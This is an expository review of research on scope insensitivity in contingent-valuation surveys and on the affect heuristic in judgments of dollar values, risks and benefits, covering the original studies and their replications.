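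Boyle argues in his 2010 foreword that respondents in the bird study had to be consistent in a way that buyers in markets do not. Shoppers can compare a small package with a large one, but each respondent saw only one program. Carson and colleagues report that when the same person values several amounts, he or she almost always offers more for the larger ones. Critics reply that these respondents may just be trying to keep their answers consistent.

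Boyle's point is a good reason not to call the respondents irrational, but it does not justify using their dollar figures to set damages. A court that uses a survey to price one oil spill needs a figure that would have been different if the spill had killed a hundred times as many birds.

### Some response or enough response?

In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for the rules on oil-spill damages, reported on whether surveys could measure nonuse value. According to Desvousges, the bird study figured prominently in the panel's decision to require a *scope test*, in which researchers ask separate groups about different amounts of damage and check whether the payments change. The panel also recommended yes-or-no questions framed as a vote.

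Carson and colleagues count 31 studies since 1984 that found a significant effect of scope between separate groups and four that did not. This is strong evidence against the claim that respondents always ignore quantity, but it does not show that they respond enough. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that a test for a significant effect does not specify how large the effect should be, so a survey can pass with a very small one if the sample is big enough.

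The two sides have sometimes described the same result differently. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect all the lakes in Ontario than to protect those in one small region, Muskoka. Carson found a difference of about 50% in Kahneman's original graph, and points out that Kahneman never published a statistical test of the result. A 50% difference is more than slight, but it may still be too small given how many more lakes the whole province has.

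A significant difference can also come from something other than quantity. Kahneman and colleagues discuss a survey about the effects of the pesticide DDT near Los Angeles, in which people offered more to restore two species of fish and two of birds, the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, than to restore the fish alone. The fish were much less famous than the birds. People may have offered more because they cared about eagles, without giving any weight to the number of species.

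A *scope elasticity* makes it easier to compare the size of the effects. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the payments divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. An elasticity of 1 means that payments rise in proportion to quantity, and 0 means that they do not rise at all. The following elasticities come from the bird survey and three others that Kahneman and colleagues describe:

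| What people valued | Increase in quantity | Increase in average payment | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas in four western states | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Nonfatal road injuries prevented in the UK | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |
| Lower risk from chlorinated water | About 600 times | About 300% | 0.22 |

An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable, because the 57th wilderness area may well be worth less than the first and the areas differ in size. The chlorination survey is a better test of whether people respond enough to scope, because it dealt with tiny risks and small payments.

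In *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, Carson and Mitchell (2000) surveyed residents of Herrin, Illinois, a town of about 10,000 people. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but also creates chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer, and a carbon filter would remove them. To explain the risks, the researchers showed people a ladder that compared the risk with other dangers, with the lowest part magnified. They also compared one reduction, of 2.43 deaths a year per 100,000 people, to smoking 11 cigarettes in a lifetime instead of 65.

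The answers did depend on the size of the risk reduction. People offered $3.78 for a reduction of 0.004 deaths per 100,000 (one in 25 million) and $15.23 for a reduction of 2.43 per 100,000 (about one in 41,000). Carson and Mitchell could therefore reject the hypothesis that people ignored scope.

Payments in strict proportion to risk would have required almost $2,300 for the larger reduction. Few households could easily afford that, so some departure from proportionality makes sense. But the payment per unit of risk was about 150 times as high for the small reduction as for the large one. A government that used these answers to value a prevented death would get two figures that differed by the same factor. The answers did vary with scope, but far too little for this purpose.

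Kahneman and colleagues regard weak responses to scope as inevitable and call it naive to expect small changes in method to overcome a general rule of human judgment. An experiment by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, as reported by Carson and colleagues, counts against so strong a claim. They compared several ways of explaining small risks. A verbal description produced almost no sensitivity to scope, but with one of the visual aids, payments rose nearly in proportion to the reduction in risk. This suggests that people can use quantity properly when they can see what it means, which also fits Kahneman's view that people neglect numbers they cannot easily interpret.

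In 2010, Boyle still considered it difficult to establish whether survey values respond to scope. Many researchers had turned to *choice experiments*, in which each person chooses among programs that differ in size and cost. Boyle cites a comparison by Foster and Mourato in which values from choice experiments were more sensitive to scope than those from contingent valuation. But he also cites evidence that choice experiments may exaggerate what people would really pay by more than contingent valuation does.

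## The affect heuristic in dollar values, risks and benefits

Kahneman's explanation of the bird survey assumes that people can turn a feeling into a sum of money. *Affect* is the feeling that something is good or bad, which can be as slight as a reader's reaction to the word "treasure" or "hate." In *The affect heuristic* (2007, a reprint of a 2002 chapter), Slovic, Finucane and colleagues propose that people attach such feelings to their mental images of things and consult them when making judgments. To say how dangerous a chemical plant is, a person would have to weigh accident rates, emissions and safety rules that she knows little about. But she already knows how she feels about chemical plants, so she bases her answer on that feeling.

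### Dollar answers as expressions of attitude

Economists who defend contingent valuation treat a carefully obtained dollar answer as the kind of preference economic theory describes. Kahneman and colleagues argue that it expresses an *attitude*, a favorable or unfavorable evaluation that the person could also express with a smile, a donation or a rating.

Attitudes often break the rules that economists expect preferences to obey. One such rule is that a preference between two states of the world should not depend on how someone describes them. But attitudes depend on how a person pictures the thing, so the same packaged meat can appeal more as "95% fat-free" than as "5% fat." People also form attitudes toward things one at a time, and these attitudes do not always predict which thing they would choose after comparing them.

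If dollar answers express attitudes, they should rank public causes in much the same order as other expressions of attitude do. Kahneman and Ritov tested this in 1994 with 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. They wrote headlines about 37 public problems and added a proposed response to each, such as a program to protect the peregrine falcon from pollution. Each visitor judged between 9 and 19 problems on a single scale. Some stated their WTP, and others rated their political support for the response, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would expect from making a voluntary contribution. The researchers ranked the problems by their average score on each scale and correlated the rankings:

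| | WTP | Support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | .84 | | |
| Importance | .76 | .84 | |
| Satisfaction | .84 | .87 | .85 |

These correlations are nearly as high as they could be. Chance differences between samples limit how well any two rankings can agree, and the reliability of the four measures (roughly, how well each would agree with a repetition of itself) was only .85 to .90. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities roughly estimates what it would be without these chance differences. For WTP and support, the estimate is .84/√(.87 × .85), or .98. For WTP and importance it is .87, so people apparently distinguish somewhat between what is important and what they would pay for.

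Kahneman and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

X = A + S + e

X is a response, such as the average payment offered for the falcon program. A is the affect toward the program, which influences the answers to every question about it. S is whatever affects only the answers to a particular question, and e is random error. They claim that A accounts for much more of the variation in responses than S does, which is why different questions rank the issues so similarly.

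A study of punitive damages, the money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment, shows what S can include. In 1998 Kahneman, Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave 899 adults who were eligible for jury service descriptions of cases in which a firm was liable for an injury. There were 28 cases, and each person read 10. Separate groups rated how outrageous the firm's behavior was, rated how severe the punishment should be, or set an amount in dollars. The rank correlation was .92 between punishment and awards, .86 between outrage and punishment, and .80 between outrage and awards. Two further experiments varied the harm and the size of the firm:

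| Question | Effect of more severe harm | Effect of a larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| How outrageous was the behavior? | None | None |
| How severe should the punishment be? | Higher ratings | None |
| How much should the firm pay? | Higher awards | Higher awards |

These differences make sense because recklessness is equally outrageous whether or not it hurts someone badly, and a payment that would ruin a small firm may mean little to a large one. Awards and punishment ratings both depend on the harm, which may explain why awards agreed better with punishment ratings than with outrage.

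Like the Tom W. study, both of these studies correlate the average answers of separate groups, though Kahneman and colleagues checked that a few people with unusual answers had not produced the results. John Payne and colleagues instead had the same 190 people value five environmental goods in dollars and on rating scales, in sessions two weeks apart. The rank correlations ranged from .67 to 1.00, but with only five goods to rank, chance would produce a correlation of .67 or more over 10% of the time.

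An economist can also reply that ordinary preferences predict these correlations. Someone who cares more about falcons than about potholes should call the falcons more important, support their program more strongly and pay more for it. The correlations therefore show that the answers have a common source, but not that the source is a feeling. Kahneman and colleagues cite the punitive damages study in reply, because jurors are not buying anything and a theory of consumers cannot explain their awards. A common explanation for jurors and survey respondents is attractive, but the two groups could give orderly answers for different reasons. The case for attitudes over preferences rests more on results that preferences should not produce, such as insensitivity to scope.

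Kahneman and colleagues concede that someone could accept their account of hypothetical answers and still keep the economic model for decisions with real consequences. They think economists such as Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, who criticize contingent valuation, hold this position.

### Two gambles and a five-cent loss

Prices and ratings do not always agree as well as they did at the museum. Slovic and Tversky asked people to evaluate one gamble with 29 chances in 36 of winning $2 and another with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9. People rated the safer gamble as more attractive, with an average of 13.2 on a 20-point scale compared with 7.5, but they put a lower price on it, $1.25 compared with $2.11. Slovic and Tversky's explanation was that people naming a price focus more on the prize, because both are in dollars. In terms of Kahneman's formula, the part specific to the question was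 large enough here to reverse the ranking.

Adding a small possible loss to a gamble can make it more attractive. Slovic and colleagues offered 96 students a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble. When the gamble gave a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise paid nothing, 33% chose it. When it otherwise lost them 5 cents, 61% chose it, although the loss makes the gamble worth about 4 cents less on average. Hsee's dinnerware study found the opposite effect, in which adding something good made the whole less attractive.

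Slovic and colleagues suggest that $9 alone evokes no clear feeling, because people do not know whether it is a good prize, but that $9 with a possible loss of 5 cents feels excellent. They originally predicted the effect without mentioning affect, arguing that the tiny loss makes the prize easier to place on a scale from unattractive to attractive. Both explanations fit the result, so it shows that people use an attribute that is easy to evaluate, but not that they do so by feeling.

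### Why risky things seem less useful

In surveys, people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial, even though risk and benefit are different properties. They see smoking and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and safe. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue that risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because society would ban a very dangerous activity that brought little benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the inverse relationship in people's ratings was related to how much they liked each thing, as it should be if they use their liking to judge both risk and benefit.

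The correlation alone is weak evidence, because it depends on which activities the researchers choose. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked Swedish adults about 64 activities, including taking cocaine, smoking, shoplifting, reading, resting and drinking water. A well-informed judge with no feelings would probably find a negative correlation in that list. People might also dislike something because they have concluded that it is dangerous, which would make affect the result of the judgment. Finucane and colleagues therefore ran two experiments.

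In one study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Half could take as long as they liked. The others saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, then heard a beep until they answered. If people fall back on affect when they cannot stop to think, the negative correlation between their risk and benefit ratings should be stronger under time pressure.

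The results weakly support this prediction. For each student, the researchers correlated the risk and benefit ratings across 21 of the items, excluding cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. The average correlation was −.45 under time pressure and −.33 without it, with p = .05 in a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .11. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students averaged 4.4 seconds per risk rating and the others 5.5.

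The difference was larger when the researchers correlated risk with benefit across students for each item, to see whether those who considered, say, alcohol more beneficial also considered it safer. The average correlation was −.37 under time pressure and −.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlations were −.71 and .07. The correlation was more negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items, but the same few students rated every item, so these are not 23 independent tests.

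### Information about one side only

The other experiment tried to change people's feelings. Finucane and colleagues had 213 students in Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. The students then read a short passage about each technology and rated the technologies again. One group read that the risks were high, one that the risks were low, one that the benefits were high and one that the benefits were low. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits. The low-risk passage on nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and federal inspectors but did not mention how much electricity it produces.

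Students who read that passage lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing about its benefits. This fits the affect heuristic, because reassuring information should make people feel better about nuclear power, and that feeling should improve both ratings. A student who reasoned that society tolerates dangerous technologies only when they are useful would instead have lowered the benefit rating.

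Individual answers fit the prediction less consistently. The passage changed the rating it was meant to change in only half of the 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. Selecting these cases may exaggerate the link, since a student who rated everything more carefully the second time would be more likely to change both ratings. Across all 657 cases, the other rating moved as predicted 34% of the time and the opposite way 22% of the time.

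Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half of them recruited in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original passages and registered their plans in advance. As in the original study, they compared how much each passage changed the rating it addressed with how much it changed the other one. Across the 12 combinations of technology and passage, these changes correlated −.87 in the American sample and −.84 in the British one, compared with about −.75 originally. The average changes in the ratings that the passages did not address were:

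| What people read | Rating not addressed | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

People who read that the benefits were low lowered their benefit ratings but did not raise their risk ratings. In the original study, reading that benefits were low also did not raise risk ratings for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news about risk may arouse more feeling than news about benefit. This is plausible, because a passage saying that natural gas cannot power a refrigerator is unlikely to upset anyone. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

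### Other explanations for the link

Finucane's two experiments and the replication did not measure how people felt about the technologies. Their evidence for affect is the pattern of ratings, so anything else that produces the same pattern is a serious rival explanation.

People may be making a reasoned net judgment. Asked how beneficial nuclear power is, a person may subtract its risks from its advantages and report the result. Finucane and colleagues hoped to rule this out with time pressure, which should make deliberate subtraction harder and so weaken the negative correlation between risk and benefit. The correlation seems to have strengthened instead. Deliberate subtraction should also be more common among people who stop to think, but Skagerlund and colleagues found weaker negative correlations among students who did better on a three-question test that included the bat-and-ball problem.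 The relationship was modest after the researchers allowed for general intelligence (r = .32, p = .043), and with only 41 students it could easily be much smaller.

The information experiment does not help to rule out net judgment, because someone who reports net benefits will lower her benefit rating when she learns of new risks, as the affect heuristic also predicts. The failed condition is a problem for both explanations, since both predict that risk ratings should rise when people learn that benefits are lower.

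Another possibility is a *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression of a thing improves judgments of its separate qualities. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles the affect heuristic, and the two are much the same if the overall impression is a feeling. But the impression could also be a belief, such as that experts approve of nuclear power, or people could want their answers to be consistent. Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether the correlation depends on the same people rating both risks and benefits. Average ratings of the 64 activities correlated −.86 when one group rated only the risks and another only the benefits, and −.85 when the same people rated both. A wish for consistency therefore cannot explain the group result, though some people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good."

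A better test would change people's feelings directly. Efendić and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Carmen Keller and colleagues in which photographs of houses in flooded areas made people perceive more risk. But such photographs also make floods easier to imagine and remember, so the result could reflect availability rather than affect.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to separate the affect heuristic from the availability heuristic in an experiment with 143 people. Participants had to recall either more or fewer deaths among people they knew, and the experiment used images to vary how they felt about the risks. Recall influenced judgments of risk more strongly than the images did. The recalled deaths also appear to have changed people's feelings, which then influenced their judgments, so the two heuristics may work together. The result depends on the strength of each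 manipulation, and more disturbing images might have reversed it.

Evidence on mood is inconsistent. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues found in 2014 that a bad mood strengthened the negative correlation between risk and benefit. In the American half of the replication by Efendić and colleagues, the correlation was stronger among people in a pleasant mood, though few participants were in a bad one. Efendić and colleagues measured mood but did not try to change it, and a mood is different from a feeling about nuclear power.

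The information experiments show that learning about a technology's risks changes how people judge its benefits. Affect is a simple explanation, and the time-pressure result somewhat favors it over deliberate subtraction. But no experiment described here measured people's feelings about a technology and showed that those feelings mediated the effect of one rating on the other.

### One panda or four

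Unlike the bird survey, *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) varied feeling as well as number. People were asked how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw a dot for each panda, and others saw a cute picture instead. People who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one, but the number made almost no difference to people who saw pictures.

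Hsee and Rottenstreich propose that people can value things by feeling or by calculation. Someone who calculates may start with a value for one panda and raise it for four, but someone who goes by feeling responds to the presence of an endangered panda, and three more add little to the feeling. *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* describes value based on feeling as nearly a step function, which jumps as the number goes from zero to one and then stays almost flat. The answers in the bird survey were just as flat as the number of birds increased.

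The panda experiment is better evidence than the bird survey that feeling contributes to extension neglect, because the number of pandas mattered in one condition and hardly at all in the other. However, the picture may have moved people to give about as much as they were willing to donate to any one cause, which would leave them little room to give more for four pandas even if they were paying attention to the number. Feeling cannot be necessary for extension neglect, since people make the same kind of mistake about colored balls in an urn.

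Feldman and Tam (2021), in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, repeated another experiment from the paper, this one comparing music books with cash. They again found that monetary value mattered less when people received music books, which arouse more feeling, than when they received cash. The difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in responses, compared with 2% in the original, and an online atlas of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.
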